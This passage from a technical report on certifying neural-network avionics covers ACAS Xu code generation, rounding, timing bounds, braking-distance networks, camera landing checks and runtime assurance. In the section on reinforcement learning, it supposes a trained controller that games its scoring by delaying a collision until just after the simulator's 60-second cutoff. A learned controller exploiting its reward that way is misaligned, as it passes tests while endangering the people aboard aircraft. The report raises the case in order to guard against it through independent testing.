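The other times come from Boniol and colleagues, who ran ten million random states through each version. Some of these figures are hard to interpret. The table's average of 123 microseconds is about 40 times the lookup time implied by Julian and colleagues' 2016 measurements, perhaps because the program was still fetching parts of the 944 MB file from disk. The shortest network time was 0.009 microseconds, but one evaluation takes 13,000 multiplications, which no desktop processor core can do that quickly. Some of the timed runs therefore cannot have evaluated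 a whole network, and the average may be unreliable too.

Boniol and colleagues also tested the networks and diagrams on small embedded boards, where the full tables did not fit:

| Board | Networks, average | Networks, longest | Diagram, average | Diagram, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeagleBone Green | 514 µs | 16,358 µs | 7.4 µs | 5,786 µs |
| BeagleBone X15 | 72 µs | 5,267 µs | 2.9 µs | 1,064 µs |
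| RISC-V board | 279 µs | 4,574 µs | 5.4 µs | 404 µs |
| Kria KR260 | 199 µs | 1,400 µs | 3.1 µs | 188 µs |

Even the slowest evaluation takes less than 2% of the one second between advisories. The diagram's longest evaluation time on the BeagleBone Green is nearly 800 times its average, but an evaluation involves at most about 130 questions, so the delay probably came from other activity on the board, such as the operating system interrupting the program. On a programmable chip controlled by a program running without an operating system, the diagram's evaluation time varied only between 1.2 and 2.2 microseconds. The diagram used less than 2% of the chip's logic but more than 70% of its built-in memory.

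### Turning a trained network into avionics code

An applicant who needs the scores may still choose a network, but must then show that the aircraft's program computes the same function as the trained network. The draft industry standard also requires this. *Towards AI-based applications certification* (Pagetti, 2023) describes an implementation process that preserves the trained model's "semantics", meaning the function it computes.

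ACETONE, a code generator from the French aerospace research agency ONERA and its partners, is designed to produce C code that engineers can trace to the network's description and whose running time they can bound in advance (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle et al., *ACETONE*, 2022). It reads the description, orders the layers and writes simple loops for each one. It writes the weights into separate files and fixes the size of every array before the generated code runs. A reviewer can match each block of code to a layer, but cannot tell from this why any weight has its value.

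The developers check the result by running the same inputs through the original network and the compiled C program. The published test in ONERA's *ACETONE* repository uses 1,000 inputs for an ACAS Xu network, or about one for every 9,000 states the network would have to cover at the resolution of the current tables. An applicant with the reference table can test all of those states.

### Number formats and rounding

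The two programs may give different scores even if both are correct, because the result of computer addition can depend on the order. In the common four-byte floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Adding another 1 gives the same result, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Training software and avionics code often add a layer's products in different orders.

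De Albuquerque Silva's *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* reports early tests in which the generated code matched one ACAS Xu network exactly. For a larger network, whose layers narrow from 128 units, the scores differed by up to 0.0046. That is 19 times the gap between neighbouring four-byte floating-point numbers between 2,048 and 4,096, so ordinary rounding in scores of that size would explain the difference.

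If no score can be off by more than 0.0046, rounding cannot change the advisory in any state where the two best scores are more than 0.0092 apart. The applicant could list the remaining states and examine them individually. But 0.0046 is only the largest error seen in a test, so the applicant would need a proven limit or a full run on the aircraft's computer.

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because the order of addition does not affect the sum, as long as the totals stay within range. In the same early tests, an integer network with the same layer sizes matched its reference exactly, and its time limit was a third lower. However, converting a trained network's weights to integers changes the network, so the applicant would have to compare the converted network with the table again.

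### Limiting the running time

A system that must respond every second needs a limit on its slowest response, called the worst-case execution time. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) points out that being fast is not enough. A tool such as OTAWA calculates the worst-case execution time from the compiled program and a model of the processor rather than from test runs.

A network suits this kind of analysis because it does nearly the same work for every input. How the code is written still makes a large difference. ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse, compares three code generators on the ACAS Xu network that narrows from 128 units:

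| Code generator | Measured time (cycles) | Calculated limit (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| ACETONE | 533,767 | 6,128,253 |
| Keras2C | 1,104,134 | 36,838,054 |
| uTVM static | 681,708 | 6,765,413 |

The Keras2C code takes about twice as long to run as ACETONE's, but the calculated limit on its running time is six times as high. The code selects each layer's function at run time, so OTAWA cannot determine which layer comes next and uses the slowest one every time. The largest layer has 16,512 of the network's 28,229 parameters. Counting all six layers at that size would give 3.5 times the actual number of parameters.

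The two columns come from different processors, because OTAWA had no model of the newer one used for the measurements. The gap between them is therefore weak evidence of how cautious the analysis is, but it does show why an applicant needs a limit for the actual aircraft computer. At an assumed one billion cycles per second, 500 evaluations would take 0.27 seconds at ACETONE's measured speed but 3.1 seconds at its calculated limit. Only the measured speed would meet the one-second deadline, but the applicant has to show that the calculated limit meets it.

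Faster code can help, but the usual ways of speeding up code make it harder to analyse. *A predictable SIMD library for GEMM routines* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2024) speeds up matrix multiplication by processing several numbers at once. To keep the code traceable and its timing predictable, the library is compiled without optimisation and allocates no memory while the program runs. Boniol and colleagues measured the size of their diagrams after heavy compiler optimisation, so a version built under these stricter rules could be larger and slower.

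Another option is to spread the work over several processor cores. In *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) assign a network's layers to different cores. An image-recognition network ran only 8% faster on four cores, because the layers that took the most computation had to run one after another. The small ACAS Xu networks would gain nothing from this method, since every layer needs the result of the one before. An applicant could instead evaluate different intruders or candidate states on different cores.

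Cores that share memory can also delay one another. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues add a margin to every time limit instead of calculating these delays. In their tests, one layer was much slower than usual in one of ten runs. An applicant who needs several cores to meet the deadline would have to justify the size of that margin for the aircraft's own processor.

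## Certifying learned controllers that have no reference table

Decision diagrams, safety nets and state-by-state comparisons all start from a table that holds the right answers, but most learned functions proposed for aircraft have no such table. How much of the collision-avoidance argument applies to them depends on which of six features they share with ACAS Xu: a trusted reference, few inputs, a finite grid, a handful of possible outputs, weights that stay fixed in flight, and one decision per second.

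### What each feature contributes

The trusted reference matters mainly because it defines what counts as an error. Without one, nobody can count a network's mistakes or store corrections for them. The applicant can instead prove that the network's outputs have properties any correct answer must have, or measure outcomes, such as how often simulated encounters end in a near mid-air collision.

Checking every state is practical when a controller has few inputs. A controller with 15 inputs and ten values for each has 10¹⁵ states, and the computer that could check all the current Xu states in an hour and a half would need about 380 years to check that many. Larger problems need either proofs that cover whole regions of states at once or random tests, which give only an estimate.

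The finite grid is partly a design choice, since equipment can round its inputs. Rounding suits a system that chooses between a few turns, but a controller that holds an aircraft steady would move in jerks if its inputs were rounded. Without rounding, the applicant needs proofs that cover the space between grid points, with a margin for numerical error in the aircraft's computations.

When a network chooses among five advisories, each choice is either right or wrong. A controller that can command any turn rate between −3 and 3 degrees per second will almost never match a reference exactly, so the applicant has to set a tolerance and show that small errors do not build up. A constant error of 0.1 degrees per second in one direction puts the aircraft 6 degrees off its intended heading after a minute.

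Every proof and test result applies to one particular set of weights, so the evidence would no longer be valid if the network kept learning in flight. Developers can instead collect data in service, retrain the network on the ground and verify the new version.

A whole encounter is easier to analyse when the controller makes fewer decisions. A one-minute collision avoidance encounter involves 60 advisories, whereas a controller that moves the control surfaces 50 times a second makes 3,000 decisions in the same time. Reachability analysis can overestimate the aircraft's possible positions a little more at each step, so after 3,000 steps it may be too imprecise to prove anything. An alternative is to find an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after any single decision the controller can make. The applicant then has to analyse only one step.

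### Networks that replace a physical calculation

Manufacturers have accurate programs that calculate quantities such as braking distance, but some are too slow or too large to run on board. A network can approximate such a program, and the program then serves as a trusted reference even when it has too many input combinations to check them all. Physics often provides a further constraint, such as that braking distance should never fall as speed rises. It also helps if errors in one direction are harmless.

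Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, use both facts to train a network that provably never underestimates the reference. They divide the input space into cells and require the network's value at the lowest corner of each cell to be at least the reference's value at the highest corner. For any point x in a cell with lowest corner y and highest corner y′,

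$$g(x)\;\ge\; g(y)\;\ge\; f(y')\;\ge\; f(x)$$

where f is the reference and g is the network. The first and last steps hold because neither function ever decreases. The developers train the network to satisfy the middle step and then check it in every cell.

Suppose a reference program gives braking distances of 800 metres at 100 knots and 950 metres at 110. The network must return at least 950 metres at 100 knots. Its output at 104 knots then can't be less than 950 metres, which is the most the true distance can be. This requirement makes the network overestimate the distance at 100 knots by at least 150 metres.

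Gauffriau and colleagues ensure that the network's output never decreases as its inputs increase by allowing no negative weights and using tanh, an activation function that always rises. ReLU would not work well, because with non-negative weights it can produce only convex functions. Rounding causes less trouble here than in collision avoidance, because it never reverses the order of two numbers. The airborne version's output therefore never decreases either, provided that its tanh routine never decreases and its additions always run in the same order. The developers then have to repeat only the corner check on the aircraft's computer.

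They tested the method on an unnamed aircraft function with six inputs. In flight, the system starts an action only if the function's output is below a threshold, so an overestimate can delay the action but never trigger it wrongly.

| Network | Root mean squared error | Test points not underestimated | Proof for all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.3 | 65.1% | No |
| Ordinary training, with 300 added to every target | 302.6 | 100% | No |
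| Guaranteed overestimate | 309.3 | 100% | Yes |

The guarantee makes the typical error almost a hundred times larger than with ordinary training, though Gauffriau and colleagues consider the result acceptable for this function. Much of the added error comes from the coarse grid. It has 150,000 points, which is only about seven values for each of the six inputs, and halving the spacing would take 64 times as many points.

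A reviewer could also ask whether the network is necessary. At four bytes per number, the network takes 68 kB, while a table with one value for each of the 150,000 points would take 0.6 MB. The table would give the same guarantee with a smaller error, so the network makes sense only if the equipment doesn't have room for the table in memory.

In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a doctoral thesis written with Airbus, Vidot (2022) measures where an already trained network breaks the physical rule that a worse set of brakes must never give a shorter braking distance. The network estimates an aircraft's braking distance from 15 inputs and has two hidden layers, of 30 and 29 units. Ten of the inputs describe the condition of the four brakes, each of which can be normal, altered, in emergency mode, burst or released.

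The inputs can describe 225 brake conditions. In 10,800 pairs of these, one condition is worse than the other. For each pair, a solver searches for a case that breaks the rule and a case that obeys it. If it finds only violations, the rule fails throughout that region of the input space. If it finds both, Vidot divides the region and searches again. After the first round, the share of the input space that broke the rule lay between 0.03% and 11.57%. After five rounds, which took less than ten hours on a laptop, the range had narrowed to 1.39% to 1.61%.

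The result maps the regions where the network fails, so the equipment could switch to a more cautious calculation there. But the percentages are shares of the input space, not of real landings. A network could also satisfy the rule while understating every braking distance by 200 metres, so an applicant would need a bound on the error as well.

Neither argument is easy to apply to a controller that steers. Overestimating a braking distance is safe, though it causes some needless warnings. But turning too far left is not generally safer than turning too far right.

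### Camera-based landing guidance

A small greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take 256⁶⁵⁵³⁶ forms, a number with about 158,000 digits. Almost none of these images show a runway, and nobody can write down exactly which ones do. The applicant therefore has neither a list of inputs nor a formula for the right answer. The best available specification is a set of operating conditions, such as runway type, weather, lighting and approach angle, with example images of each.

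Testing alone cannot make up for this. The developers would need about 30 million independent approaches without a dangerous error to show, with 95% confidence, that such an error occurs in fewer than one approach in 10 million. Thousands of images from the same approach would not count as thousands of independent tests.

The exact shape of the runway is known, however, and Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use it to check the network in flight. Their network doesn't output the aircraft's position directly. It marks known points on the runway, such as its corners, and reports an uncertainty for each coordinate. Conventional code then finds the aircraft position and orientation that best explain the marks:

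$$\min_{p,R}\;\sum_k \left\| \frac{\mathrm{project}(\xi_k;\,p,R)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right\|^2$$

Here ξ is the surveyed location of a runway point, μ is where the network marks that point in the image, σ is the network's reported uncertainty, and p and R are the aircraft's position and orientation. Dividing by σ gives less weight to uncertain marks. The training loss penalises both overconfidence and needlessly large uncertainties. On a public set of runway images, the reported uncertainties matched the actual errors well.

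Valentin and colleagues warn that the network can still be confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data. They therefore adapt a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite. If the network has marked the runway's four corners correctly, all four marks will closely fit some aircraft position. The system rejects the result when no position fits, which happens if one mark is far off.

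The threshold for rejection involves a trade-off. Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and orientation use up six of them, which leaves two for checking. If the errors follow the assumed distribution, the remaining mismatch s exceeds a threshold t with probability

$$P(s>t)=e^{-t/2}$$

A threshold of 13.8 rejects one good image in 1,000. At ten images a second, a one-minute approach has 600 images, so if their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection would be 45%. Reducing that chance to one in 1,000 approaches requires a threshold of 26.6. With that threshold, even a corner error that lies entirely in a direction the check can detect must be about 5.2 times its reported uncertainty to be caught, instead of 3.7 times.

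The published pseudocode compares the probability density with the threshold, but it should compare the cumulative probability. With four corners, the density is highest for the best fits, so a programmer who followed the pseudocode literally would reject good images and accept bad ones. An applicant's requirements-based tests should catch this error, since the check is ordinary code.

Other errors can escape even a correct version of the check. If the network marks the corners of a parallel runway with the same dimensions, the marks are consistent with one another and the system calculates a precise position relative to the wrong runway. The network could also mark a plausible runway halfway between two parallel ones. It locates each corner by scoring every cell of a coarse grid laid over the image and taking the weighted average of the cell positions, so if both runways received equal scores,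 the average would lie midway between them. Detecting either error requires another source of information, such as satellite navigation or a radio landing beam.

Guidance that steers an aircraft to a landing needs much stronger evidence than the runway-sign classifier, whose output a pilot can ignore. Part of that evidence has to come from equipment that does not depend on the camera.

### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

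In reinforcement learning, a network controls a simulated aircraft, a program scores the outcome, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise future scores. As Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) explain in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, there is no fixed dataset, because the controller's actions determine which data it encounters next. An authority therefore can't review the training data in advance, and no example has a correct answer attached.

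A controller trained by reinforcement learning lacks the years of simulation that the ACAS X table has been through since it was new, and its training is less thorough. Dynamic programming scored every state of the ACAS X model, whereas reinforcement learning improves the controller mainly in states that the training encounters reach. If 1.5 in every 10,000 encounters end in a near mid-air collision, a million training encounters contain only about 150. Developers can add dangerous encounters, but they have to know which ones to add. A gap in the training encounters may explain why Boeing's collision avoidance network failed to turn away from some intruders at the minimum permitted distance.

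The scoring is also part of the specification, and a controller can earn a high score in ways the developers did not intend. If the simulator ends every encounter after 60 seconds, training might favour a manoeuvre that delays a collision until the 61st second. Testing in the same simulator would not reveal the fault, so the applicant needs to test the controller on encounters from a separately developed model and have collision-avoidance specialists review the scoring rules.

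If the controller has as few inputs as ACAS Xu, the applicant can round them to a grid and record the controller's output at every grid point. The resulting table shows what the controller does, not what it should do, but a program can test each entry against a formula for safe advisories. Jeannin and colleagues tested about 649 billion points of an ACAS Xa table this way, so the computation is manageable. Their formula covers only climbs and descents, so a controller that orders turns would need a new one.

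Developers can then compare the new controller with an existing system in simulated encounters. Suppose ACAS X has 1.5 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters and the new controller has 10% fewer. In a million encounters, the expected counts are 150 and 135, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In ten million, they are 1,500 and 1,350, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Some encounters should include another aircraft that carries ACAS X, to test coordination.

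### Runtime assurance

When the applicant can't show in advance that a controller is always safe, another component can limit what the controller does in flight. This approach is called runtime assurance, and ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, covers it. The basic design adds three parts to the learned controller: a monitor that checks whether the aircraft is still safe, a simpler backup that developers can verify by conventional methods, and a switch that gives control to the backup when the monitor detects a problem. Vidot argues for runtime assurance from the certification principle that a function may perform poorly in some conditions if the rest of the system prevents or mitigates any unsafe result.

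The switch has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a learned controller steers an uncrewed aircraft, and the backup is a climb at 1,500 feet per minute. An intruder approaches head-on at the same height, with a closing speed of 800 feet per second. If the aircraft accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, as in the earlier example of a safe climb, it needs 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The designer then adds margins for delays and measurement errors:

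| Allowance | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining 100 feet of height | 5.6 s | 4,450 ft |
| Gaining another 75 feet, in case the altitude readings are wrong | 3 s | 2,400 ft |
| Waiting for the monitor's next check | 1 s | 800 ft |
| Switching to the backup and starting the climb | 1 s | 800 ft |
| Error in the measured distance | – | 250 ft |
| Radius of the collision zone | – | 500 ft |
| Switching threshold | – | 9,200 ft |

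The backup must therefore take over when the aircraft are 9,200 feet apart, 11.5 seconds before they would meet. Taking over later would leave too little time in the worst case, while taking over earlier would interrupt the learned controller in encounters it would have resolved by itself with less disruption. This threshold applies only to level flight at one closing speed, so a real monitor would recalculate it at every check, for both a descent and a climb.

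The calculation assumes the intruder stays level. If the intruder starts climbing at 500 feet per minute as it crosses the threshold, it gains about 91 feet before reaching the collision zone. With the longest allowed delays, the aircraft flown by the backup gains about 183 feet. The two aircraft are then 92 feet apart vertically, which is a near mid-air collision even though the sensors, monitor and backup all worked as designed. Allowing for such an intruder would raise the threshold to about 13,400 feet. If the intruder climbed as fast as the aircraft flown by the backup, no threshold would be high enough, and the backup would have to descend instead.

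Shared equipment can also make the controller and the monitor fail together. If both rely on the altitude that the intruder's transponder reports, one faulty transponder can mislead both. Suppose the controller acts unsafely in one encounter in 1,000 and the monitor fails in one in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both occur in one encounter in a million. If a common cause makes the monitor fail in a tenth of the encounters where the controller acts unsafely, both occur in one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. The applicant therefore has to estimate how often the monitor fails when the controller acts unsafely.

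The switch also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If it returns control as soon as the aircraft is outside the threshold, the learned controller may steer straight back across it, and the aircraft may alternate between two manoeuvres. The backup could instead keep control until the intruder has passed.

Runtime assurance works best where a simple safe action exists. An aircraft on approach can usually climb away and try again, and a braking calculation can fall back on a cautious stored value. But a controller that keeps an unstable aircraft in the air needs a complete flight controller as its backup. Even with a good backup, EASA's Level C limit might apply to the learned component.

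### What authorities have approved

Authorities have approved learned functions that advise or warn pilots. Besides the cruise-altitude network that Collins Aerospace developed, the clearest public example is an Embraer system that warns pilots if the aircraft may not be able to stop on the runway. When Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, approved the system in December 2025, it announced a special condition for AI, which is a set of requirements for a novel feature that existing rules do not cover. The system uses small networks with frozen weights, which calculate quickly with little memory, and it can't operate the aircraft's controls.

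This function appears to resemble the braking-distance networks, where physical laws and a safe direction of error make strong evidence possible. ANAC's announcement includes neither the software level nor Embraer's evidence, so other applicants can learn little from it about how much evidence they would need.

*Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (Asian Aviation, July 2026) reported that EASA had also certified Embraer's overrun warning system, for the E-Jet E2 family. The article mentions Embraer's algorithms but not neural networks. EASA probably approved the same networks as ANAC, since its certification followed ANAC's, but the article does not confirm this. EASA has separately said that it already applies its first two AI concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

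Camera-based systems are at an earlier stage. The Swiss company Daedalean developed one that detects other aircraft and alerts the pilot of a light aeroplane. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company expected approval by early 2025. That summer, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with EASA and the FAA, which is not itself an approval. According to Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics*, the company and the FAA have also flight-tested neural-network landing guidance in research they expected to help shape certification requirements.

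No airborne controller trained by reinforcement learning is publicly known to have been approved, and guidance is only beginning to cover them. Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 automation, is still a draft. Ryan reports that EASA's AI conference that September included sessions on reinforcement learning research and a panel on the risks of advanced automation.

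EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, but it is a gap analysis of ED-324/ARP6983, so requirements that an applicant could follow would probably take longer. In the United States, Agogino and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their recommendations on evidence. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a research project that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

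### Which evidence to demand

Until such requirements exist, an authority has to decide case by case. The table below suggests evidence it could demand. A controller that matches several rows needs the evidence from each.

| Feature of the controller | Evidence to demand | When to refuse or restrict it |
|---|---|---|
| A reference gives the right answer for every possible rounded input | A full comparison on the aircraft's computer, and simulations of the effect of rounding | Some differences from the reference have neither a correction nor a justification |
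| A trusted calculation exists, but has too many inputs to check them all | A proof that errors stay within a limit or always fall on the safe side, and a map of any regions where the proof fails | Neither direction of error is safe, and no limit on the error is available |
| No reference exists, but the inputs are few | A check of every grid state against a safety formula, proofs between grid points, and analysis of whole encounters | Specialists can't agree on what counts as safe |
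| The input is a camera image | Stated operating conditions, tests on independent flights, and an in-flight check that uses other sensors | The only check relies on the same camera |
| The output can take any value in a range | A limit on the error, and proof that errors do not build up over time | A small constant error can lead to an accident |
| Training used trial and error in a simulator | A review of the scoring rules, tests in a separately developed simulator, a comparison with an existing system, and runtime assurance | No verified backup can take over in time |
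| The controller makes many decisions per second | A proven limit on its running time, and an invariant that every decision preserves | The monitor can't respond before the aircraft becomes unsafe |
| The weights change in service | New verification of every version before it flies | The controller updates itself during flight |
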